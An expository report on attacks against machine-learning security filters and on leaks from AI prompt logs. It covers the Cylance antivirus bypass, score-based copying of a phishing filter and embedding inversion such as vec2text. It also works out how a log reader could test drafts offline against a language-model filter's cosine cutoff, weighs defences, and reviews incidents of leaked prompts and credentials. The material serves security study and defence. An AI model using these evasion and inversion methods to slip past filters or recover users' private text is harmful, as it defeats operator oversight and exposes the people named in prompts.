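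The researchers installed Cylance and switched on verbose logging, which records much more detail than usual. They then gave it a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, with one byte changed. Cylance detected the file and logged a score of −852. By trying other files, the researchers worked out that the scale ran from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless.

The decisive step was reverse engineering the product, or working out how it operated from its compiled code. Cylance's product scored files on the customer's own machine, so it came with an encrypted copy of the model. The researchers found the model and the component that computed the scores, then wrote a small program that used this component to score any file they chose. The program gave the altered Mimikatz a score of −0.852764.

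This agreed with the −852 in the log once they adjusted for the different scale. The wrong component would have been unlikely to produce that score by chance, since there are 2,001 whole numbers from −1000 to +1000. They could then score files on their own and watch the calculation as it ran.

The code measured 7,000 features of each file. The network converted these to 256 values, then to another 256, and finally to a single score. A separate mechanism compared the file with a few dozen known groups of files and could override the network. The researchers looked for features that were easy to change and had a large effect on the score, because they judged that disguising malware as one of the approved files would mean changing too many features, some very hard to alter. By adding harmless material to the altered Mimikatz, they raised its score from −852 to 999.

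### How often the bypass worked

Skylight reported that the product accepted 340 of 384 modified malicious files (88.54%), which Skylight's summary rounded to "close to 90%". The CERT Coordination Center, a part of Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on security flaws, gives the reported rate as approximately 85% in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), also known as VU#489481. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives it as over 83% of the 384 files. The three figures may come from different stages of the same test, because Skylight improved its results by adding the material more than once.

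Cylance told the CERT Coordination Center that the bypass succeeded 50% of the time in its internal tests. The note doesn't say which files Cylance used or whether it repeated the modification, so the reason for the lower figure is unclear. The centre concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. At 50%, someone with three malicious programs would have a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one accepted, if the results were independent.

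Cylance also objected to the word "universal", saying that the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Skylight had anticipated this objection and run modified files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, where no other component stopped them.

Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing, because it didn't consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Cylance released a fix within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected this to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but thought an attacker could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. Cylance told the centre that it had fully fixed the problem. On 7 September,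 Skylight wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

### How much the scores mattered

Pearce and Landers trained their copy on the recorded scores. Without the scores, they could at best have learned whether each email arrived. They might still have built a copy from that information, but experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest it could have taken many times more emails.

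Ashkenazy and Zini needed the log much less. It gave them the scale and a number to check their work against, and reverse engineering gave them almost everything else. Without the log, they could have compared their extracted model's verdicts with the installed product's. If a model with a wrong component agreed with the product half the time by chance, eleven matching verdicts in a row would have been about as convincing as the single matching score.

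MITRE gives the log a larger role than Skylight does. MITRE says that verbose logging exposed the model's inner workings, and that the researchers used the scores to work out which attributes helped or hurt a file. It also says the bypass worked because the second mechanism overruled the first. Skylight says its researchers learned about the features from the code and the model file, and gave up on the idea of triggering the override. Skylight's account of what the log contributed is more reliable because Skylight did the work.

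The CERT Coordination Center warned that Skylight's method would probably reveal manipulable features in other security products that use machine learning. Removing scores from the logs would do little to prevent this if customers have the model on their own machines. A filter for a hosted language model usually runs on the operator's servers, where users can't examine it directly, so the Proofpoint case is the closer comparison for an outsider studying such a filter.

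Pearce and Landers were outsiders who read scores that the product had sent out, and Ashkenazy and Zini read a log on a machine they controlled, so neither pair stole a central audit log. Both pairs could choose what to submit, unlike an intruder who has only last month's exported log, and neither case shows how good a copy of the filter that intruder could train from a company's ordinary mail.

### Logs in MITRE's catalogue of AI attacks

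ATLAS is organised like MITRE's ATT&CK and gives each technique a number. In March 2025, MITRE added AML.T0063, "Discover AI Model Outputs", which covers outputs, such as class scores, that the system does not need in order to function and that its makers did not intend users to see. According to the entry, these outputs can be found in logs and in API responses, the replies that a service sends to other programs, and can help an attacker identify weaknesses in the model.

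Both cases fit this definition, although Proofpoint's customers did use the header. An auditor might also object to the word "need", because auditors use the score to judge how close a decision was.

A related technique, AML.T0047, "AI-Enabled Product or Service", covers attackers who reach a model by using a product built on it. According to MITRE, this indirect access may reveal details of the model or its inferences in logs or metadata. MITRE files the Proofpoint and Cylance cases under both this technique and AML.T0063. For Cylance, AML.T0047 covers having the antivirus program, and AML.T0063 covers switching on its verbose log.

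Each technique also has a maturity rating, defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique works in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means that a real attacker has used it in an incident. In the July 2026 edition, AML.T0063 is rated "Demonstrated" and AML.T0047 is rated "Realized".

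AML.T0047 includes any attack through an AI product, so its higher rating isn't evidence that criminals have read filter logs. In one of its cases, fraudsters fed generated video to a face recognition service to get into a tax system. MITRE's account doesn't mention recorded scores.

The *Discover AI Model Outputs* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, repeats the definition of AML.T0063. It doesn't yet link the technique to any of the files or other digital objects that D3FEND uses to connect attacks to defences.

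### Later cases and criminal use

No documented case has turned up, in ATLAS or elsewhere, of a criminal using a filter's recorded scores to evade it. PromptRiskDB's copies of the ATLAS records, *ProofPoint Evasion* and *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, label both cases as exercises. These are the only two of the first 27 ATLAS cases that MITRE files under AML.T0063. The technique's "Demonstrated" rating suggests that the later cases don't include a criminal one either, since such a case should have raised the rating to "Realized".

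Attackers can also copy a model without finding scores in a log, as in another ATLAS case involving the antivirus company Kaspersky. Researchers labeled a collection of malicious and clean files with the predictions of Kaspersky's product and trained their own model on them. They also reverse-engineered the part of the product that extracted features on the user's machine. Most of the files they then crafted evaded Kaspersky's model.

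The nearest criminal case found is in PromptRiskDB. *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* describes phishers who altered company logos on fake login pages to evade a model that looked for visual imitations of known brands. They blurred, cropped or stretched the logos, or left out the company name. The model missed the pages, but other parts of the detection system caught them. Nothing in the record suggests that the phishers had seen any scores, and they wouldn't have needed them to make such simple changes. The record mentions logs, but as the place where the altered pages were discovered.

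The lack of a known criminal case is only weak evidence that criminals don't do this. A phishing email that gets through because its author studied the scores can look just like one that the filter happened to miss. If the author worked from a copied log, the operator would have to notice the copying to tell the difference.

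## What can be recovered from logged embeddings

Suppose the operator of the phishing filter deletes the prompt from the sample entry but keeps the embedding so that engineers can still search the log for similar prompts. The entry no longer shows Maria Lopez's name, but someone who obtains the entry may be able to recover the name. An attacker can often reconstruct all or much of a text from its embedding, a technique researchers call embedding inversion. An embedding can also help an attacker get past a filter that compares embeddings.

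### Why an embedding is not a hash

Engineers train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings near each other, because that makes embeddings useful for search and filters. Someone who holds a prompt's embedding can therefore embed a guess with the same model and measure roughly how close it is in meaning, even though the embedding itself is an unreadable row of several hundred decimals. A hash, the fixed-length fingerprint that a cryptographic function computes from a piece of data, only lets them check whether a guess is exactly right, because a good hash function gives completely different results for two texts that differ by one letter.

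The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, a model that produced only two numbers per text might give the target prompt (0.6, 0.8). If a guess about baking bread gets (1, 0), its similarity to the target is 0.60. If a guess about verifying a login gets (0.8, 0.6), its similarity is 0.96, so the attacker knows that the second guess is much closer. A filter that returns scores helps an attacker in the same way, but with a logged embedding the attacker can calculate the score without contacting the filter.

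### How vec2text works

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced vec2text, an inversion method that several later studies build on. They describe the attacker's task as a search. Given an embedding e and the model φ that produced it, find

```
x̂ = the text x for which cos(φ(x), e) is highest
```

The attacker must be able to run the embedding model φ on texts of their choice, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can, but doesn't need access to its internals. They can't try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows more than 10^143 sequences of 32 tokens. Vec2text therefore starts from an informed guess and improves it.

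To get that first guess, the attacker trains a language model to generate a text from its embedding. Training requires many texts paired with their embeddings, which the attacker can produce by running public text through φ. Morris and colleagues used five million Wikipedia passages for one embedding model. They calculated that embedding five million passages of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

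The first guess usually has the right subject but many wrong details. The attacker embeds this guess and gives a second trained model the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the text of the guess. The model writes a corrected text, which the attacker embeds, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds. In a more thorough version, the attacker keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

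One target was a Wikipedia sentence about the German painter and glass artist Nabo Gass, born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess got his name right but gave his birth date as 11 August 1974 and his birthplace as Erlangen. Its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess had the right year and occupation but still the wrong day and town, although its similarity was 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth added the comma and had a similarity of 1.00.

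A name or date can therefore be wrong even at a similarity of 0.99, though it is almost certainly right at exactly 1. Some of the vec2text researchers had shown earlier that two texts with no words in common can have similar embeddings, but they found no sign that such collisions were a problem in the vec2text experiments.

The attack depends mostly on embedding each new guess. In one test, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, but a version that never embedded its guesses recovered only 4.2%. The starting point made little difference. After 20 rounds, the attack recovered 50.0% of texts when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the trained model's guess.

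### The original results and a second team's check

Morris and colleagues attacked two embedding models: GTR-base, an openly available model for text search, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The table gives the share of texts they recovered exactly.

| Embedding model and text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
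| OpenAI, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The prompt in the sample entry has 19 words, so it would probably fit within 32 tokens.

Vec2text was also tested on hospital notes from a version of the MIMIC-III database in which researchers had replaced the removed names with invented ones. It recovered only 26% of the 32-token notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names, which matters more to someone whose name is in a log. Where it failed, it sometimes came close, turning "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson".

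Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the main experiments with the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released. From GTR-base embeddings, they recovered 94.0% of the short texts, slightly more than the original 92.0%. From OpenAI embeddings, they recovered 8.1% of the longer texts, compared with 8.0% originally, but only 4.8% of the short texts, compared with 60.9%. Morris and colleagues had trained a separate model for these short texts and never released it, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the one for texts of up to 128 tokens. Their result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 60.9% figure.

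Seputis and colleagues then tested passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding model to preserve. They took 1,000 passwords at each of three strength levels from a collection that leaked in 2015. The attack on OpenAI's model recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, and the attack on GTR-base recovered none. They embedded each password by itself. A password in the middle of a long prompt would probably be harder to recover, since the embedding also has to represent the surrounding text.

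### Newer commercial models

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text from scratch against two newer embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR-base for comparison. Training took about 155 hours in total on five GPUs. They then attacked 800 texts in each of five categories. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, a range that includes the 79-character first sentence of the sample prompt.

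Correction ran for at most five rounds with a single candidate. Texts that differed only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces counted as matches. The table gives the share of texts that matched.

| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
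| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The instructions are requests that people might type to a chatbot, so they resemble the contents of a filter's log more than Wikipedia passages do. The health-related instructions came from the same public collection as the general ones, not from patient records. Elaasar and Lopes selected them by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine".

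Elaasar and Lopes interpret these numbers cautiously. They trained each model once and report no margins of error. With 800 texts per category, sampling error could move the 47.4% by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap to 24.5%. It could easily explain the difference between 6.0% and 7.0% on code. It is unknown how much the results would change with another training run.

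They also ran no comparison without the embedding, so they can't say how much of the recovered text came from the language model predicting common phrases. Many health questions begin with words like "What are the symptoms of", which a model can fill in once the embedding supplies the subject. But a model that received no embedding would write the same text every time and match almost nothing. So the exact matches are good evidence that the embeddings leak text, but weaker evidence that health questions leak more because of their subject.

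The results don't show that text-embedding-3-small is inherently the least private of the three models. It has the longest embeddings, at 1,536 numbers each, but the models also differ in their training, and a different attack might rank them differently. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure the recovery of names or numbers separately, and they tested no defences.

These figures aren't an upper limit either. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9.0% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, while Morris and colleagues recovered 92.0% in 2023. Morris and colleagues trained their attack on Wikipedia passages of the same length as the test texts, and searched for ten times as many rounds with several candidates. Elaasar and Lopes trained theirs on web passages of up to 128 tokens. An attacker who knows what kind of text a log contains can prepare as Morris and colleagues did.

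### How length and subject change the results

Longer texts are harder to recover because an embedding has the same number of values however much text it represents. Morris and colleagues tested this on a range of public text collections, and Seputis and colleagues repeated part of the test. Both used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and short phrases the reconstruction shares with the original.

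| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets about news | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| News articles | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The two teams report the same trend but often different numbers. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used other versions of the trained model, and note that some of the original tests covered as few as 90 texts. The figures from Seputis and colleagues are probably the safer guide to what the released attack can do on unfamiliar material.

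A reconstruction with a low score can still contain some of the original words. The original attack got about half of the words right even for the news articles. Morris and colleagues add that a poor reconstruction may still reveal a text's topic, such as the area of medicine a note deals with.

Texts can also be too short for a particular attack. Seputis and colleagues found that each model did best on texts close to the length it was trained on, and the model trained on 128-token texts did poorly on 32-token texts. This may also have weakened Elaasar and Lopes's results, since their test texts were much shorter than 128 tokens.

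Recovery depends on the text's subject as well as its length. At 32 tokens with the same embedding model, exact recovery fell from 92% on Wikipedia to 26% on hospital notes, which contain abbreviations and terms that were rare in the attack's training data. Paraphrasing also lowered the match rate by 3 to 6 points for all three models that Elaasar and Lopes tested.

These results provide little evidence about very long prompts, because Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens and many embedding models accept thousands. The known risk is therefore much greater for a one-line request in a log than for a pasted contract.

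### What the attacker needs besides the embedding

Vec2text takes days to train and needs access to the embedding model. Later attacks relax one requirement or the other. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares several of them.

| Attack | Queries to the embedding model | Leaked data besides the target | Trains a model for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes | Many text–embedding pairs, unless the attacker makes them | Yes |
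| TEIA | No | A small set of text–embedding pairs | Yes |
| ALGEN | Yes | A small number of embeddings | Yes |
| ZSInvert | Yes | None | No |
| Zero2Text | Yes | None | No |

In ALGEN, the attacker uses public data to train a model that turns embeddings from their own embedding model back into text. They then learn a matrix that converts the victim's embeddings into ones this model can read. The matrix is much simpler than a language model, so even a few examples help a lot. Zero2Text uses a similar conversion but improves it during the attack, while an existing language model proposes candidate sentences.

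TEIA works without any queries, but its reconstructions are much rougher. On one set of OpenAI embeddings, they scored 0.22 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.14 for an older attack. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording is reproduced in order.

Vec2vec is meant for an attacker with no access to the model and no leaked pairs. It learns to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a familiar one by matching the overall shape of the two collections. It needs many embeddings, which an exported log could supply.

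A log can also supply pairs of prompts and embeddings, since each entry like the sample holds both. If the operator starts deleting prompts in March but leaves February's entries as they were, a log reader can use the February pairs to attack the embeddings from March. Even a customer who sees only their own records can collect pairs by sending prompts.

Hiding the embedding model's name gives limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues showed how an outsider can identify the model behind a search service without seeing any embeddings. They assume the service searches public documents and uses one of a known set of models. The attacker runs the same query through each candidate on their own copy of the documents and rules out any candidate that returns a different set from the service. Odd inputs such as random letters can separate the candidates. A log reader who has one prompt and its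 embedding can identify the model more directly by embedding the prompt with each candidate and looking for a similarity of 1 with the logged embedding.

### Checking items against a cosine cutoff

Suppose a filter blocks any text whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the embedding of a stored harmful example. The cosine of 36.9 degrees is 0.80, so the filter blocks every text whose embedding lies within about 37 degrees of a stored example's embedding. In three dimensions, the blocked region around each stored example would be a cone with the example's embedding along its axis.

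A log reader who has the stored example's embedding, the cutoff and access to the embedding model can reproduce this test exactly. They embed a draft, calculate its similarity to the example and compare the result with 0.80. A draft with a similarity of 0.90 is 25.8 degrees from the example, about 11 degrees inside the 36.9-degree cutoff. Like queries to a copy model, these checks don't appear in the operator's log.

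Even if the log omits the stored example's embedding v, a reader can solve for it if the log records each prompt's embedding u and its similarity s to v. When all the embeddings have length 1, each entry gives the equation u · v = s. For an embedding of 512 numbers, 512 independent equations are enough, just as four were enough for the toy filter's four unknowns. Recovery is harder if the filter has many stored examples and records only the highest similarity, because the reader must also work out which example each entry refers to.

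Knowing the region doesn't make it easy to leave. As with the toy filter, the attacker still has to find wording that passes and serves the attacker's purpose. If the filter has many stored examples, the draft's embedding must lie outside every cone, and moving it away from one example can bring it closer to another.

None of these inversion studies measured how often reworded texts escape a cosine cutoff while keeping their purpose. The offline check follows from the definition of the filter, but the success rate of an attack based on it would have to be tested. In a loosely related experiment, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, had a language model write search queries for documents in ten collections and measured how similar the queries' GTR embeddings were to those of the documents. The average similarity ranged from 0.75 to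 0.83 and was below 0.80 in seven collections. Texts on the same subject can evidently fall on either side of 0.80 without any attempt at evasion. But a search query covers only part of a document, so these averages don't show how a full rewording would score.

### Adding noise or rounding the numbers

The simplest protection is to add a small random amount to each number in the embedding. If ε is a list of random values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the stored embedding is

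```
φ(x) + λε
```

where λ sets the amount of noise. At λ = 0.01, Morris and colleagues found, search quality fell by only about 2%, while the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13% of its original value. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working almost completely.

The geometry explains why the useful range is so narrow. A GTR embedding has 768 numbers and a length of 1. At λ = 0.01, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28 and turns the embedding by about 15 degrees. At λ = 0.1, the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding and turns it by about 70 degrees.

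Seputis and colleagues confirmed the overall pattern on five collections. Feng and colleagues tested more closely spaced noise levels on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, which they cut to 32 tokens each. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which rates how well the first ten results match the query on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 measures shared words in any order. Both ROUGE-1 and BLEU are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

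| Noise (λ) | Search quality | BLEU | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 80 | 94 |
| 0.001 | 0.242 | 55 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 0.230 | 5 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 0.206 | 1 | 22 |

The row for 0.01 shows that noise destroys phrases more thoroughly than single words, so an attacker who can't recover a sentence may still recover a name from it. The attacks were also trained only on clean embeddings, and Morris and colleagues warn that training on noisy ones might make them more accurate. If users send the same prompt many times and the filter adds fresh noise each time, someone who reads the log can average the entries, and averaging 100 copies reduces the noise to a tenth.

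Noise does less harm in a log than in a search engine, because the filter can decide using the exact embedding and record a noisy one. But the noise makes the filter's decisions harder to audit. Suppose the filter blocked a prompt at a similarity of 0.82, just above the cutoff of 0.80. With noise of 0.01 on the logged embedding, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get about 0.79 and may conclude that the filter made a mistake. An auditor who knows the noise level can correct for the average shift, but will typically still be off by about 0.01 in either direction.

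Rounding is simpler because the operator doesn't have to choose a noise level. Seputis and colleagues stored each number as one of about 250 whole-number steps. For example, scaling the embedding [0.12, −0.48, 0.31] so that its largest value has size 127, then rounding, gives [32, −127, 82]. Converting back gives [0.121, −0.480, 0.310]. Rounding left search quality almost unchanged on their five collections. It lowered the BLEU score of the reconstructions from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection, but only from 35.9 to 27.3 on the Quora questions.

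That is a surprisingly large effect for such small errors. If the largest value in a 768-number embedding were 0.2, rounding would typically change each number by about 0.0005. That is half the weakest noise level in the table, and noise at that level left most of the text recoverable. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different set-ups, as their different scores for the undefended SciFact texts show. Seputis and colleagues say that an attacker who knows about the rounding could train for it, but they didn't test such an attack.

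### Secret transformations and encryption

An operator could instead transform the embeddings in a way that only they can reverse. One proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues treat this as no protection at all because scaling leaves an embedding's direction unchanged. For example, multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by 3 gives (1.8, 2.4). The original has length 1, so an attacker can recover it by dividing the new embedding by its length, which is 3.

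A secret rotation is harder to undo. The operator multiplies each embedding by a secret matrix Q, which rotates it without stretching it. A quarter turn, for example, takes (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The angles between embeddings stay the same, so the operator can still search and compare them without losing accuracy. Someone without Q can't compare their guesses with the logged embeddings, which blocks both standard vec2text and the offline check against a cutoff.

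None of these studies tested rotation. Its main weakness is that an attacker who knows both the original and rotated embeddings of enough prompts can solve for Q. For embeddings of 768 numbers, about 768 independent pairs are enough. ALGEN, which learns a conversion matrix from few examples, might need fewer. A customer who can read their own records could collect these pairs by sending ordinary prompts. Using a different rotation for each customer would prevent them from using those pairs on anyone else's entries, but engineers could then no longer search across customers. Rotation also preserves angles, so any log reader can still see which prompts resemble each other.

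Encrypting the embeddings hides both the text and the similarities from anyone without the key, so a stolen backup is useless on its own. But the operator has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them, and anyone who can search the decrypted log can copy them, including an employee with normal access or an intruder using that employee's account.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the defences for systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Encrypted calculations are usually much slower than ordinary ones. That may be a problem for a search engine that has to answer at once, but an auditor who checks a few hundred entries can wait.

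### Replacing the embedding with shadow queries

Feng and colleagues wrote their search queries for SHAQ, a method that replaces a document's embedding with others instead of disguising it. For each document, a language model writes ten short queries that someone might use to find it. The system embeds these "shadow queries", shuffles them among those of other documents and keeps a separate list of which query belongs to which document. An attacker who inverts a stored embedding gets a query instead of the document.

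They set the noise defence to a level that gave search quality similar to that of shadow queries, then ran vec2text against both. Over ten collections, the reconstructions had an average ROUGE-1 score of about 40 with noise and 27 with shadow queries. The effect on search quality ranged from a loss of 0.075 on one collection to a gain of 0.038 on another.

Feng and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows how the method works. This attacker finds the nine embeddings most similar to a given one, inverts all ten and asks a language model to piece the document together. The average score rose to 34, which removed about half of the method's advantage over noise. On three of the ten collections, the attacker recovered more words than the ordinary attack did from noisy embeddings. They didn't test the noise defence against an equally well-informed attacker, so it is hard to say which defence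 would do better against one.

The attack can succeed because the ten queries together contain 48% to 80% of the document's tokens, depending on the collection. Queries written for the sample prompt might well include "phishing email to Maria Lopez". All the inversion tests used vec2text on texts cut to 32 tokens, so they don't cover longer documents or newer attacks.

The method needs more computation and storage than adding noise or rounding, because a language model must process every document and ten embeddings replace each original one. It suits document search, where all that matters is finding the right document. In a filter's log, it would still help an engineer find old prompts about a subject, but an auditor couldn't use it to check a decision, because the log would no longer contain the embedding that the filter compared with its cutoff.

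## What logged prompts reveal and how they have leaked

An attacker who has only an embedding must reconstruct the text and may get a name or a date wrong. If the log also stores the prompt, they can read the text directly. The following invented entry is from the company with the phishing filter, now with the system prompt included.

```
request_id      r-60417
account_id      a-1907
system_prompt   "You help our staff write emails. Do not promise
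                 refunds above 200 euros. Do not mention the
                 planned office closure."
prompt          "Tell our new accountant that Maria Lopez is off
                 sick until May and that the password for the
                 payroll system is [password]."
score           0.41
action          ALLOW
```

The entry contains a colleague's name, the fact that she is ill, a working password, and two instructions the company would rather keep private. It also shows that the filter allowed the message. One such label reveals little, but thousands of prompts marked "allowed" or "blocked" would give a reader a good idea of what gets past the filter. There is strong evidence that people who read others' prompts use the passwords in them, but much weaker evidence that they use personal data, system prompts or the filter's decisions.

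### Personal data in unprotected stores

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and colleagues, so a store of prompts holds intimate details even about people who never used the product. Maria Lopez, for example, appears in the prompt above but didn't write it. Researchers have found at least three large stores of prompts that outsiders could read.

| Service | Year | Contents | Cause |
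|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2025 | More than a million log lines, including chats and secret keys | Database without a password |
| Chat & Ask AI | 2026 | About 300 million messages | Faulty access rules |
| 302.ai | 2026 | More than 144,000 chat logs | Storage bucket open to the public |

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a log database on the internet without a password. The logs contained users' chats in plain text, as well as secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz reported that a visitor could have taken full control of the database, which would have let them alter or delete entries as well as read them.

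The app Chat & Ask AI kept its messages in Firebase, a Google database service, with access rules that let anyone who signed in read other people's data. An independent researcher discovered the problem, and the technology news site 404 Media reported that some of the messages were from people asking about suicide. 302.ai, which sells access to AI models from many companies, left its chat logs in an open cloud storage bucket.

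The counts in the table measure different things. One chat log may contain dozens of messages, while many lines in DeepSeek's database contained no chat. DeepSeek's store was a log database, but Chat & Ask AI kept messages so users could return to old conversations, and it would have needed them even without an audit log. An audit log with full prompts adds another copy of those conversations for the operator to protect.

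Nobody has established that thieves copied any of these three stores. Wiz's chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that the DeepSeek database was so easy to find that his team was probably not the first to find it, which is a reasonable guess but not evidence of theft. Settling the question would take reliable access records, and an intruder with full control of a database might have deleted them.

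Harm from a leaked chat is also hard to trace back to it. A phisher who read the sample entry would know that Maria Lopez is away and that a new accountant expects a message about payroll. If the accountant fell for the phisher's email, perhaps nobody would connect the email with the log.

### Credentials pasted into prompts

A developer whose program can't connect to a database may paste the whole configuration file into a chatbot, password included. Coding agents can do the same without the developer noticing, because they read files and send the contents to the model. A thief who finds a password can try it immediately, but the owner of the account can see the attempt. Researchers can therefore test whether someone is reading prompts by planting their own credentials in them.

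HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, reports a large experiment of this kind in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of fake credentials, which security researchers call canary tokens. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the credentials were keys to an empty AWS account. No legitimate system had a reason to use these keys, and if someone tried one, the team could look up the prompt it came from.

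A used key proves that someone obtained text from that prompt, but not necessarily where they obtained it. A customer may send a request to a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes it to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers. Researchers can narrow down the source by comparing routes. Suppose they send ten keys directly to a provider and ten more through a gateway to the same provider. If someone uses only the keys sent through the gateway, the gateway is the more likely source. If someone uses keys from both routes, the provider is more likely.

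#### The theft of about 200 cloud keys

Dragos found signs of break-ins at at least three providers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest, in which someone stole a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in one request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The thief obtained every request from those periods.

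The thief tried some keys within hours. They listed storage buckets, searched the AWS services where companies keep passwords, and tried to create new users so they could return later, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS in all. One attacker appears to have broken into two providers, because someone used secrets from both on the same rented server. On 1 November, this attacker used ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing tool, only to check that keys they already had still worked. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the thefts until the researchers told them.

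The provider was handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the thief copied those too. This is a strong inference, because a thief who could tell the bait from real requests would have had good reason to leave the bait alone.

The experiment can't show what share of all prompts leaks. Most of the two million prompts didn't go to that provider in those periods, so two hundred keys out of two million, or 0.01%, would not be a reliable estimate. A thief may also read a prompt without trying the key in it, so the number of keys used is only a minimum for the number of prompts leaked. Planted keys also wouldn't reveal a thief who was looking for medical details or system prompts.

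#### Live traffic or stored logs

An attacker can copy prompts as they arrive or steal them from a log later. Deleting logs sooner helps only against theft from a log.

Dragos concluded that the October thief copied live traffic. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have had access close to where requests arrived. The thief could still have stolen a log, because the server that receives requests may record the ones it rejects. The timing also fits live copying, since someone who took a stored log would normally have obtained requests from other days as well. That argument works only if Dragos had sent keys to the provider on other days.

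Stored prompts have leaked too. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI notified customers that prompts sent to the company in June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had stored samples from requests to three models in a private online repository for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then included a credential for that repository in code on the company's public GitHub page. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which contained five decoys from security researchers. *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* (TrustList) reports that the outsider then tested the secrets they had found.

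Together AI's incident is the provider incident closest to the theft of an audit log. The company had an ordinary reason to keep the prompts, and stored them in a second location with a separate credential. Unlike the three open stores, this one definitely lost data to an outsider.

Another provider, Phala, described an incident closer to live theft. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November, an attacker controlled a server that handled requests for one DeepSeek model. These dates fit the theft of the 200 keys, but The Hacker News doesn't name the provider in that case.

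#### Resellers who kept the prompts

Some of the people who used the planted secrets were sellers on a marketplace for AI models, who got them without breaking into anything. They offered the lowest prices, switched on request logging and kept what it recorded. According to The Hacker News, they seemed to be private individuals on home internet connections.

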